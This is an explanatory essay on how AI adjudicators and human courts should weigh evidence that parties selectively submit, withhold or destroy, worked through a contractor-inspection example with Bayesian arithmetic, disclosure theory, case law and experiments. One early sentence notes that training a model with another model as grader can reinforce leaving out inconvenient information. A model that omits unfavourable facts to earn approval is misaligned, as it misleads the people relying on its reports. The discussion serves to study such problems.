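# How AI adjudicators should reason about evidence that the parties selected or withheld

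## Ruling on evidence that the parties chose

An adjudicator is a judge, a jury, an AI system, or an arbitrator hired by both sides to decide in place of a court, who rules on a disputed fact. The parties are the people or organisations that want opposite rulings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, the judge in an adversarial trial is passive and the parties must supply both the arguments and the evidence. What they submit makes up the record, which is all the evidence the adjudicator sees. Each party usually knows things that the adjudicator does not, and each gains by showing what helps it and withholding the rest.

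This problem already arises for AI systems in at least three settings. The first is arbitration on documents alone. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), AAA-ICDR (2025), a large provider of private dispute resolution, offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases, and a human arbitrator reviews the outcome. The second is automated fact-checking, where a language model receives a claim and a handful of documents, some of them written by people with a stake in the answer. The third is AI training, where developers have one language model grade another's answers. The training reinforces whatever earned a high grade, which can include leaving out inconvenient information. A language model that gives the verdict in any of these settings is an AI judge.

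### How a record of true items misleads

A record can mislead even if nobody lies. Suppose a customer says that a contractor's work is defective. The contractor has reports from all ten inspections of the work but submits only three, which are genuine and all show a pass.

The other seven reports may record failures that the contractor chose not to submit. This is selective disclosure, which means submitting true evidence that helps one's case and withholding true evidence that hurts it. The contractor may instead have shredded those reports, which lawyers call spoliation, and then no later order can recover them. Or the contractor could hand over all ten reports among thousands of delivery notes and emails, so that the adjudicator has everything but may never reach the pages that matter.

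Inspection reports of this sort are verifiable evidence, meaning evidence that a party can withhold but cannot fake. People do forge real reports, but assuming they can't separates the problem of withholding from the problem of forgery. An adjudicator could confirm with the inspector that all three passes are authentic and still know nothing about the other seven.

Science has a similar problem. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, a review of selective publication in economics, explains that when researchers or journals choose findings because they are statistically significant or surprising, the published estimates are biased and readers form distorted beliefs.

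### The burdens and the standard of proof

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two rules that courts use when the evidence leaves them unsure. O'Connor (2005), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*, distinguished them. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The burden of production determines which party must produce evidence at a given point in the proceeding, and a party that fails to meet it may never get the issue considered. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis, treats the burden of production as a way to divide work, because the court does not search for evidence itself and needs a rule for which party must bring some.

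*Schaffer* shows how much the burden of persuasion can matter. Parents in Maryland challenged the education plan that a school district had offered their disabled son and wanted the district to pay for his private schooling. The administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district bore the burden, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then placed the burden on the party seeking relief, which is the default rule and here meant the parents. Justice O'Connor added that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

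A court needs a tie-breaker of this kind because it has to rule for somebody. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case in the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann described fact-finding as a system in which "the only values are 0 and 1". If the tribunal remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses and the law treats the fact as not having happened. Baroness Hale agreed that a judge must decide one way or the other, though she thought that judges can generally do so without relying on the burden. AI judges do not always have to decide, since the designer of a fact-checking system can let it answer "not enough evidence".

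The standard of proof says how convinced the adjudicator must be. In ordinary civil disputes the standard is "more likely than not", and one common interpretation of that is a probability above 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives 0.95 as a possible figure for "beyond a reasonable doubt" and 0.75 to 0.8 for "clear and convincing evidence", an intermediate American standard. The thresholds follow from the costs of error. Under this account an adjudicator should rule against a defendant when

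probability of liability ÷ (1 − probability of liability) > cost of a wrong ruling against the defendant ÷ cost of a wrong ruling in the defendant's favour.

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.9 if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

### Three passes and three answers

To get from evidence to a probability, the adjudicator needs a likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, in its simplest form, then says

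posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds,

where the prior odds are the odds before the observation and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a small example. A fact-finder starts with even odds that the accused is guilty, and then learns that blood from the crime scene matches the accused's type, which half the population shares. A match is certain if the accused left the blood and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of guilt become 2 to 1, or 67%.

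In the contractor's case, suppose each inspection passes with probability 0.4 if the work is defective and 0.8 if it is sound. Suppose also that the inspections are independent given the state of the work, and that the prior odds of a defect are even. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, for defective versus sound work, and each failure has a ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3. If the contractor submits three passes, how likely is a defect?

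Suppose first that a neutral person drew three of the ten reports at random. The probability that all three are passes is 0.4³ = 0.064 if the work is defective and 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is 1/8, the odds of a defect are 1 to 8, and the probability of a defect is 1/9, or 11%. An adjudicator who forgets that anybody chose the three reports gets the same answer.

If the contractor instead searched the ten reports for three passes, and would have submitted three whenever it could find them, its submission establishes only that at least three of the ten inspections passed. With defective work, the chance of no passes is 0.006, of exactly one 0.040 and of exactly two 0.121, for a total of 0.167. The contractor therefore finds three passes with probability 0.833. With sound work, that probability is 0.9999. The likelihood ratio is about 0.833, and the probability of a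 defect is 0.833/1.833, or about 45%. The three authentic passes lower the adjudicator's estimate by only about five percentage points, from 50%, because a contractor with defective work could usually have produced them too.

Finally, suppose that the contractor submits every pass it has. If it submits only three, the other seven tests must have failed. The three passes contribute a factor of 1/8 as before, but the seven failures contribute 3⁷ = 2,187. The likelihood ratio is 2,187/8, or about 273, and the probability of a defect is 273/274, or 99.6%.

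| How the contractor's three passes reached the record | Probability of this submission if the work is defective | Probability if the work is sound | Likelihood ratio for a defect | Probability of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of three reports | 0.064 | 0.512 | 0.125 | 11% |
| Any three passes the contractor could find | 0.833 | 0.9999 | 0.83 | 45% |
| Every pass the contractor had | 0.215 | 0.0008 | 273 | 99.6% |

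The documents are the same in every row, and only the rule by which they reached the adjudicator differs. The adjudicator has to model that rule as part of the evidence.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a coin that is biased two to one towards either heads or tails. A speaker flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips four, six and nine came up heads. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a later essay on the same example, calculates the probability that the coin favours heads. It is 0.89 if the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, but 0.06 if the speaker reports all the heads and only the heads. The later essay also warns that a large pool of evidence gives a selective reporter plenty to choose from. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time still produces about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, enough to persuade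 a trusting listener that it favours tails. A contractor with thousands of inspections on record can select from them in much the same way.

In both essays, the remedy is to condition on the speaker's decision to say something as well as on what was said. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door, the contestant should switch. But if the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses, even though the contestant sees the same empty room.

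None of this justifies throwing out evidence because a party chose it. Yudkowsky also warns against doing that, and the contractor's case supports him, since even the three passing results it sought out make a defect slightly less likely.

### When silence is evidence

Missing evidence counts against a claim to the extent that we would expect to find that evidence if the claim were true. The popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as a general rule. If researchers test a drug carefully and see no harmful effects, that is some evidence that the drug is safe, because the tests would probably have revealed any harm. If nobody tested the drug, the lack of reported harm is very weak evidence of safety.

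What the adjudicator can infer from the seven missing reports depends on how the other three were selected. If the contractor shows every pass it has, each missing report is a failure, because a pass would have appeared in the record. If a neutral person draws three reports by lot, the other seven would be missing whatever they contained, so their absence carries no information. A contractor that stops at three passes falls in between. It would have stopped there even if it had eight, so the adjudicator cannot infer seven failures, but the three reports still lose most of their weight as evidence because the contractor chose them.

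In a comment on his own essay, Yudkowsky observed that a listener's belief should rise as a one-sided advocate goes on making points and drop sharply when the advocate stops, because the listener then learns that there are no more points to come. The same applies to the contractor. If it presents every pass it has, one at a time, then after the third the adjudicator knows only that there are at least three, and the probability of a defect is 45%. When the contractor stops there, the probability jumps to 99.6%. It would have needed seven passes to bring the final probability below one half (six leave it at 56%, seven bring it to 17%).

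So selection does not always leave the adjudicator worse off. If the adjudicator knows that the contractor shows every pass, three passing reports reveal the results of all ten inspections, far more than three reports drawn at random would. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Sørensen and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general result. Selection that an evaluator anticipates can make evidence more or less accurate, depending on the shape of the distribution behind the data, and with normally distributed noise it makes the evidence more accurate. Both results depend on the adjudicator anticipating the selection.

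In practice an adjudicator will rarely know which rule the contractor followed. If it gives equal prior weight to the contractor showing every pass and the contractor stopping at three, the probability of the submission is the average of the two rows in the table, about 0.524 if the work is defective and 0.500 if it is sound. That puts the probability of a defect at 51%. If the adjudicator gives the show-everything rule a weight below about 44%, the probability of a defect falls below 50%. So the ruling can depend on a guess about the contractor's habits, and the record may contain no evidence about them.

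### Who wins

The customer is seeking relief, so the customer bears the burden of persuasion and has to show that a defect is more likely than not. The customer loses if the probability of a defect is 11% or 45%. The customer wins only if the adjudicator treats the three passes as all the passes the contractor had, which raises the probability to 99.6%, high enough to win under the criminal standard too.

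The 45% result is the uncomfortable one, because the customer loses a fairly close case while the contractor withholds seven reports that would very likely settle it. Moving the burden of persuasion to the contractor does not help, because the contractor would then have to show that the work is probably sound, and a 55% probability is enough. With a threshold of one half, the burden matters only in an exact tie. It matters more under a stricter standard. At a threshold of 0.75, neither side could prove its case, so whichever side bore the burden would lose.

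A duty to hand over the other seven reports would help the customer much more. O'Connor relied on something similar in *Schaffer*. The parents had argued that the burden should fall on the school district because it knew more. She answered that federal law already entitled parents to see all the school's records on their child and to obtain an independent evaluation, so the district had no unique informational advantage. The customer in the inspection case has no such right so far.

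Courts should not rely too heavily on the exact figures. Legal probabilism, the programme of analysing trials with probability theory, is a minority view among legal scholars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics object that nobody can supply the numbers for most real evidence, and some hold that fact-finders do and should compare whole explanations of what happened. That is a fair objection to a court that tried to compute 45.4%, but it doesn't justify taking the evidence at face value. A fact-finder who compares explanations still has to ask which account better explains why the court has three reports and not ten.

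### Four views of what to do

There are four main views of how an adjudicator should respond, and they differ most over the missing seven reports.

One view is that if a party could have produced a report and did not, the adjudicator should presume that the report was unfavourable, which lawyers call an adverse inference. A second view is that the adjudicator should demand a reasonably complete record, and apply the burden of proof if it does not get one, rather than guess what the missing reports contain. A third view relies on the opponent, who has a strong motive to supply what the contractor left out. The two-sided trial rests on this theory, as does debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. A fourth view is that the adjudicator should fix its decision rule in advance, announce how it will treat missing reports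 and keep to that, because parties will adapt their submissions to whatever it does.

Much of the disagreement is factual. The reliability of inferences from silence depends on how well the adjudicator can notice that something is missing and judge why, and how well AI judges do either is an open question. Demanding a complete record works only if the AI judge withholds judgment when the evidence does not settle the matter, and it works far better if the judge can obtain what is missing. Relying on the opponent fails if the customer never learns that there were ten inspections or cannot get the reports. The case for a rule fixed in advance depends on how easily parties can discover an AI judge's habits and tailor their evidence to them, and on whether publishing the rule makes that harder or easier.

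## The view that silence should count against the silent party

The contractor with ten inspection reports submitted only three, all passes. It might have stopped at three however many passes it had, so the probability of a defect was 45%, and the customer lost. People who think silence should count against the silent party would prevent this by having the adjudicator treat every report that the contractor could have produced but didn't as a failure.

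If a contractor with eight passes submits only three, the adjudicator counts the other seven tests as failures, puts the probability of a defect at 99.6% and rules against it. If it submits all eight, the likelihood ratio for a defect is (1/2)⁸ × 3² = 9/256, and the probability falls to about 3%. Each further pass lowers the adjudicator's estimate, so every contractor submits all its passes. A contractor that submits three therefore has only three, and the adjudicator is correct to assume that its other seven tests failed.

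This argument is strong, and an adjudicator can use it without investigating. An AI arbitrator that works from uploaded files may have no power to search the contractor's office, but it can still ask why the files contain three reports and not ten. The inference also puts pressure on the party that can most easily resolve the doubt. Livermore's *Absent Evidence* (1984) quotes at length the legal version of the argument, by the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. He reasoned that an "honest and therefore fearless claimant" would naturally have produced the evidence, so a party that fails to produce it probably fears what it would show.

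### Unraveling, step by step

Economists call the contractor's predicament unraveling. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) independently worked out the argument for the case where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

Suppose an inspector rates each building from 1 to 5, with every rating equally likely, and records the rating on a certificate that only the contractor sees. The contractor can show it or stay silent. A reader then estimates the rating, and the contractor wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

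If nobody showed a certificate, the reader's best estimate for every building would be the average, 3. Contractors with a 4 or a 5 can beat that by showing their certificates, so they do. Only contractors with a 1, 2 or 3 are then silent, and the reader's estimate for a silent contractor drops to 2. Contractors with a 3 therefore show theirs. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s show theirs too. In the end only contractors with a 1 are silent, and the reader who assumes the worst about them is right. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) states the general principle that in every group that stays silent together, some member would strictly prefer to break away.

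The argument depends on four conditions. The reader has to know that the party holds the evidence. The evidence has to be verifiable, because otherwise contractors with a 1 would show a forged 5. Disclosure has to cost little. If showing a certificate costs as much as one rating point is worth, contractors with a 2 do better by staying silent, and silence then means a 1 or a 2. Finally, the reader has to be sceptical. If the reader kept estimating a 3 for silent contractors, those with a 1 or a 2 would have a reason to stay silent.

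A court case can come close to meeting all four. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop to be valued. The apprentice removed the stones, and the goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence and returned an empty socket. The boy sued. Only the goldsmith, who had kept the stones, could say what they were worth. The Chief Justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed it was not of the finest quality, they should presume the strongest against him and award the value of the best jewels that would fit the socket. The goldsmith had the evidence, could hardly have faked a cheap stone to match the boy's description without risk, and could have produced the real one at no cost.

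### When the party may have nothing to show

In most disputes the reader is less sure what the party holds. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye (1985) showed that this uncertainty is enough to stop the unraveling, because the reader cannot tell whether a silent party is hiding evidence or has none.

Suppose a maintenance log would be favourable to the contractor with probability 0.8 if the work is sound and 0.4 if it is defective. The contractor shows the log if it has one and the log is favourable, and otherwise stays silent. If the contractor has the log with probability 0.9, the chance of silence is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 when the work is defective and 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 when it is sound. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.64/0.28, or about 2.3, which raises the probability of a defect from an even prior to about 70%. If the contractor has the log with probability 0.3, the ratio is 0.88/0.76,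 or about 1.16, and the probability of a defect rises only to about 54%.

| Probability that the contractor holds the log | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of a defect after silence | Probability that the contractor is hiding an unfavourable log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 70% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 54% | 15% |

The contractor's silence in this example has a likelihood ratio of at most 3. An adjudicator who puts the probability of a defect at 20% on the other evidence should therefore go no higher than 43% after the silence, even if it is certain that the contractor has the log. Silence can decide a fairly close case, but it is not enough for a customer who has almost no other evidence.

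An obvious objection is that evidence is often missing for innocent reasons. Livermore lists several such reasons why a party might not call a witness. The lawyer may not know what the witness would say. The testimony may be favourable but the witness unpleasant, or the testimony may repeat what others have said, or it may not matter. He argues that without a way to tell which explanation is true, an adverse inference "is more likely to be wrong than right". He thinks letting the party explain does not solve the problem, because the court then spends as much time on the reason for the absence as it would have spent hearing the witness.

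Livermore is right about the case in the last column of the table, where the contractor probably never had a log. An adjudicator who concludes there that the contractor is hiding a bad log will be wrong 85% of the time. If the adjudicator then treats that log as evidence, it will put the probability of a defect at 75%, when the right figure is 54%. But this is only an objection to presuming that a bad log exists. The likelihood ratio already accounts for contractors who are silent because they have nothing to produce, and silence still moves the estimate by four points. The more common innocent explanations are, the closer the ratio gets to 1.

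Silence can even favour the silent party. Suppose contractors keep a log mainly when a job is going badly, so that one with defective work has a log with probability 0.9 and one with sound work has a log with probability 0.4. Suppose also that a contractor who has a log withholds it with probability 0.6 if the work is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Silence then has a probability of 0.64 if the work is defective and 0.68 if it is sound, so it slightly favours the contractor. An adjudicator therefore needs to ask how likely the evidence is to exist under each party's account, and not just guess whether "they must have had one". The answer may already be in the record, for example in a contract clause that requires a log, or in an invoice for the inspector's visit.

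### Reasons for silence in recent theory

A party may also hold a favourable document and not submit it, because finding it takes a week or because it contains a trade secret. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this and Dye's problem in one model, where each party has a private cost of disclosing that the reader can only guess at. If every party has the same cost, the result is the older theory of disclosure costs. If the cost is zero for some parties and infinite for others, the result is Dye's theory, because a party with nothing to show stays silent just as a party with an infinite cost does.

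In the log example too, only the product of two probabilities matters: that the contractor holds the log, and that it would submit a favourable one. If the contractor holds the log with probability 0.9 but would submit a favourable one only half the time, the silence ratio is 0.82/0.64, or about 1.3, and the probability of a defect rises to 56% instead of 70%.

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that a disclosure cost need not produce any silence, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, silence looks so damning that even parties with poor news will bear the cost of disclosing it. When they fitted the model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found many companies volunteering bad news, which the model with one fixed cost rules out. The costs that best explained the data were high on average and varied widely between companies. This variation makes it harder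 for an adjudicator to judge whether disclosure would have been costly for a particular party.

A silent party may also be hiding something milder than a failure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies parties whose private information is the age of an otherwise accurate observation. Under its assumptions, the difference in value between one age and the next shrinks as observations get older, so any positive cost of certification prevents full disclosure. Parties with fresh observations certify them, while those with stale ones all stay silent. A contractor's silence may therefore mean only that its last inspection was four years ago.

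Ali and colleagues describe a different exception. A buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she would pay gains nothing, because the monopolist will then charge her that much. Ali and colleagues show that when full revelation never benefits the party that reveals, equilibria with partial or no disclosure are possible, and silence need not be bad news. This matters more in bargaining than in adjudication, where a party with a conclusive document usually wins by showing it.

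The adjudicator's reasoning can also go wrong. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, model a litigant who has private information and may also hold hard evidence. If the private information is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value, the evidence can mislead, because the fact-finder is then relying mostly on a theory of why the litigant disclosed or withheld it. A mistake in that theory can do more harm than the evidence does good.

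### What courts ask before they infer

English courts' conditions for counting silence against a party match the theory fairly well. A Court of Appeal judgment reported in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025) traces the modern law to *British Railways Board v Herrington* (1972), in which a child got through a broken railway fence. The railway called no evidence about the state of the fence, so it could not complain when the court drew reasonable inferences about the facts the railway had "chosen to withhold".

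*Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), a claim over a child's injuries at birth, set out four principles for missing witnesses:

1. A court may sometimes draw an adverse inference when somebody who probably knows something important about a disputed issue does not testify.
2. The inference may strengthen the other side's evidence on that issue, or weaken the evidence of the party who might reasonably have called the witness.
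3. The other side must first have produced some evidence on the issue, however weak.
4. A satisfactory reason for the absence rules the inference out, and a credible but imperfect reason can reduce its effect.

The third principle fits the arithmetic, since silence multiplies the odds established by the other evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 2.3, the customer's case needs a probability of about 30% on the other evidence before the contractor's silence can raise it above one half. With a ratio of 1.16, it needs about 46%.

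The UK Supreme Court loosened these principles in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021). Mr Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria with qualifications in computing, made more than 30 unsuccessful applications for management and IT jobs within Royal Mail and claimed race discrimination. Royal Mail called none of the people who had rejected him, only two managers who knew how recruitment generally worked but could not say why he was turned down. Mr Efobi argued that the employment tribunal should have inferred that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters knew his race when they rejected him.

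Lord Leggatt thought that courts risked making the subject too technical, when it should be a matter of "ordinary rationality". He listed four considerations:

- whether the witness was available;
- what relevant evidence the witness could reasonably be expected to give;
- what other evidence there was on the same points;
- how significant those points were in the case as a whole.

He added that no set of legal rules could capture how to weigh them.

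The tribunal had drawn no inference. To win on appeal, Mr Efobi had to show that any reasonable tribunal would have drawn one, and he did not. Lord Leggatt saw no reason to expect an employer to call witnesses in case they remembered something that helped the other side. Many people, some of them at an outside agency, had taken part in the decisions. They had sifted thousands of applications, and the tribunal had found no reason to believe that they looked at the boxes giving Mr Efobi's place of birth. Even with both inferences, he would have shown only a difference in race and a difference in treatment, which is not enough to require an employer to explain itself.

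Royal Mail would probably not have called dozens of recruiters whichever way their evidence pointed, so their absence was weak evidence of what they would have said. It is harder to say whether two general witnesses were an adequate substitute for the people who made the decisions. The Supreme Court accepted that the decision-makers' absence might have hurt Royal Mail badly if the burden of explaining had shifted to it.

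Cost can also be a good enough reason not to call a witness. Mondaq's *Drawing an adverse inference from absent witnesses* describes a 2018 clinical negligence case in which a hospital trust said that calling a particular witness would have been disproportionate. The court considered the witness's role "tangential", and the Court of Appeal upheld the judge's refusal to draw an adverse inference. The claimant could have called the witness herself, which also counted against her.

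Singapore's Court of Appeal uses a shorter test in divorce cases where one spouse accuses the other of hiding assets. Under *Koh Bee Choo v Choo Chai Huah* (2007), the evidence must establish a prima facie case against the silent spouse, meaning one that would succeed if unanswered, and that spouse must have had particular access to the information. The second requirement is a legal version of Dye's condition. The first is stricter than is mathematically necessary, but it prevents one spouse from winning simply by naming an asset that the other cannot prove does not exist.

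### Evidence that a party destroyed or lost

If a party shreds a report, the case for an adverse inference looks even stronger, because people rarely destroy documents that help them. But records also disappear in ordinary clear-outs. Maguire and Vincent's *Admissions Implied from Spoliation or Related Conduct* (1935) describes a dispute in Missouri in which customers sought refunds of railway freight charges, but many of the shipping records no longer existed. One railway's witness said that keeping all its station records for the period would have taken more than 11 miles of shelving. A court-appointed official found that the railways had been negligent but not fraudulent, and still applied the presumption against a spoliator. A federal judge overruled him in 1933, holding that negligence was not enough. Maguire and Vincent found no judicial opinion that deliberately treated mere carelessness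 as an implied admission.

Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has taken the same approach to electronic records. It applies when a party loses information it should have preserved for litigation because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or tell the jury that it may or must presume this, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. Gross negligence is not enough. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that information lost through carelessness could have favoured either party.

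That reasoning is right about accidental losses, which affect good and bad records at the same rate and so have a likelihood ratio of 1. But the judge often cannot tell whether a loss was accidental. Suppose one log in ten disappears by accident, and contractors deliberately destroy one in ten of the surviving logs that are unfavourable. With the same log as before and an even prior, the chance that a given loss was deliberate is only 26%, so the judge cannot find intent. Yet the loss has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 and should raise the probability of a defect to 57%. The rule discards some of this information to protect careless parties from a presumption that is usually false about them. It does not discard all of it, because the permitted cures can include letting the jury hear about the loss.

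### Silence that the law protects

Sometimes the law forbids the inference even where it would be accurate. A privilege is a right to keep certain evidence, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, out of court. Livermore notes that American courts usually allow an adverse inference from a missing witness only if the witness was peculiarly within one party's control. Privileged evidence meets that requirement better than any other kind, yet courts generally refuse to draw the inference from it. He argues that they refuse because a privilege expresses society's judgment that the party need not offer the evidence, and it would make no sense to punish the party for withholding it.

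An accused person's right to silence works similarly. In *Griffin v California* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not comment on a defendant's failure to testify and that judges may not instruct juries to treat it as evidence of guilt. The Court recognised that jurors might draw the inference on their own, but objected to a court encouraging it when it "solemnizes the silence of the accused". In American civil cases, a fact-finder may hold a party's refusal to testify against that party. In England, a 1994 Act allows some inferences from silence in criminal cases, but nobody can be convicted on such an inference alone.

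These rules trade some accuracy for other goods, such as honest conversations with lawyers and protection from coerced confessions. An AI adjudicator that treated every silence as evidence would undo them, so its designers would have to build in the exceptions.

### Are human readers sceptical enough?

Unraveling depends on readers being sceptical, and economists have tested whether people are sceptical enough. In the experiments below, an interested party chose what to disclose, but the readers were human volunteers, not judges or AI systems.

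*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports an experiment that used almost exactly the rating game described above. A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender saw it and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent, and the receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. The main sessions had 324 participants, who each played 45 rounds with changing partners.

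Theory predicts that senders will report every number above 1 and that receivers will guess 1 after silence. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but they reported 2s only 44.5% of the time. When receivers got no feedback, their average guess after silence was about 2.2 to 2.3, so a sender with a 2 was right to hide it. Some guesses above 1 were reasonable, since silent senders did sometimes have higher numbers, but receivers guessed too high for the numbers that senders were hiding. They also underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s.

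Raising the stakes tenfold did not reduce receivers' overestimates after silence, but telling them the secret number after every round did. Their average guess after silence fell to 1.9, and in the last 15 rounds they hardly overestimated at all. This suggests that people can learn to be sceptical of silence. But courts are usually like the receivers who got no feedback, because they rarely find out what a missing document said.

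Montero and Sheth tried two other remedies in *Naivety about hidden information*. They let pairs of receivers chat for up to a minute before guessing and, in separate sessions, replaced the abstract numbers with restaurant hygiene ratings. Neither made receivers significantly more sceptical. A partial disclosure may also distract people from what is missing. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose one or two attributes. They expected receivers to be more sceptical about an undisclosed attribute when only the other was disclosed, but receivers did not become more sceptical.

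People do draw inferences from silence, but the inferences tend to be too weak, and parties take advantage of that. It would be a mistake to correct for this by always presuming the worst. Everybody in these games knew that the sender had the number, but a court often does not know whether the silent party has the evidence, and presuming the worst would then be too harsh.

The most recent experiment raises a different difficulty. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students play a game with a red urn and a yellow urn. Senders knew which urn was in use, saw some balls drawn from it, and could show a limited number of them to a receiver, who estimated the probability that the urn was red. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. Senders earned more the more confident the receiver was that the urn was red.

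When senders had one ball and could show one, they showed it 66% of the time, and receivers overestimated by about 10 percentage points after silence. When senders had 50 balls and could show one, they showed a ball practically every time, so receivers had almost no silence to interpret. Fifty draws from the yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender showed its best ball, an A would be almost worthless as evidence. Receivers who knew all this still put the probability of red at 64% on average after seeing an A. Across all the balls shown in this version, they overestimated by about 10 points, much the same as after silence in the one-ball version.

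An adjudicator that sets a tight page limit creates the same situation, because every party can fill its pages with favourable documents and point to the limit when asked about the rest.

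## The view that the adjudicator should demand a complete record

A party that cites a page limit has a decent excuse for leaving documents out, so the adjudicator can infer little from the omission. People who favour demanding a complete record think the adjudicator should lift the limit and ask for the missing documents whenever it reasonably can. In their view, it should fill the gap, or penalise the party responsible, before it weighs the merits, and use the burden of proof to resolve any remaining doubt.

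In the inspection case, that means asking the contractor for the other seven reports. If the contractor would have submitted any three passes it could find, a ruling in its favour on those three alone is wrong 45% of the time. An adjudicator who reads all ten should rule for the contractor if at least seven are passes, and for the customer otherwise. It will still be wrong in about 10% of these cases, because sound work sometimes fails four or more inspections and defective work sometimes passes seven or more. The adjudicator could not do as well by drawing an inference from the contractor's silence, because the contractor would have submitted the same three passes whether it had three or ten.

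The American evidence scholar Dale Nance has worked on this view for decades. His *Missing Evidence* (1991) starts from the premise that the law has an interest in all reasonably available information about the disputed facts, and not only in a fair contest between the parties. What a court should do about a gap in the evidence then depends on how the gap arose. Neither party may have found the evidence, because nobody opened up the wall to look at the wiring. Sometimes both parties could call a witness but neither wants to, because his unsavoury past might make the jury suspicious of their other witnesses. In the most troubling kind of case, such as the contractor's, one party withholds evidence that the other can't get.

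### Weight is not balance

The balance of the evidence is how far it favours one side, while its weight is how complete it is, whichever side it favours. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced this idea of weight, and *Weight of Evidence*, a later chapter by Nance, applies it to trials. On a pair of scales, balance corresponds to the ratio of the two loads and weight to their total, so doubling both loads doubles the total without changing the ratio.

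Suppose one adjudicator has seen none of the ten inspection reports and puts the probability of a defect at 50%. Another has seen all ten, six of which are passes, and puts it at 56%. Their estimates are close, but only the first should request reports before ruling, because the second has already seen them all.

Weight has to be a requirement separate from probability, because an adjudicator can't correct for thin evidence by lowering the probability of whatever it supports. *Allocating the Risk of Error* (Nance, 2007) quotes the evidence scholar Alex Stein on why this fails. If the adjudicator lowers the probability of a defect because the customer's evidence is thin, it automatically raises the probability that the work is sound, and the evidence for that is just as thin.

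Two drug cases that Nance compares show how such a requirement works. In *People v. Park* (1978), a deputy sheriff identified a substance as marijuana by its "feel, smell, texture, and looks". The Illinois Supreme Court held that the evidence could not support a conviction, noting that reliable chemical tests were readily available. In *United States v. Bermudez* (1975), a federal court upheld a conviction that rested on an agent's identification of cocaine, but the police in that case never had the substance to test. Whether a given degree of doubt prevents a conviction can therefore depend on whether the prosecution could easily have removed it. Nance thinks the same applies in civil cases, where a claimant who establishes a 51% probability may reasonably lose if it could have presented evidence that would have moved the figure up or down.

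Nance (1998), in *Evidential Completeness and the Burden of Proof*, turned this analysis into a practical proposal. As he later summarised it, a verdict should have to meet a standard of weight as well as a standard of probability, and the standard of weight belongs to the burden of production. The court prefers the better evidence but excuses a party that could not reasonably have obtained it.

### Repair first, punish last

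Nance lists eight ways a court can respond when a party withholds evidence. The milder ones include a warning, an adverse inference and a refusal to hear the party's related evidence until it produces what is missing. The harsher ones include fines, a separate claim for damages, criminal prosecution and issue preclusion, where the court treats a disputed fact as settled against the party.

He puts recovering the evidence first, because the court can then decide on the evidence itself. Compensating the opponent, for instance for the cost of extracting the documents, comes second. Punishment to deter other parties comes last, and only to the extent that the first two do not already deter them.

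This order explains why Nance generally prefers a fine to an adverse inference. A party that deserves to win may still hide a document because it fears the court will misread it. If the court punishes that party through its findings of fact, it may reach the wrong result on the merits, whereas a fine does not affect the findings. The court cannot simply ignore the concealment either, because it seldom knows who deserves to win until it has seen the evidence.

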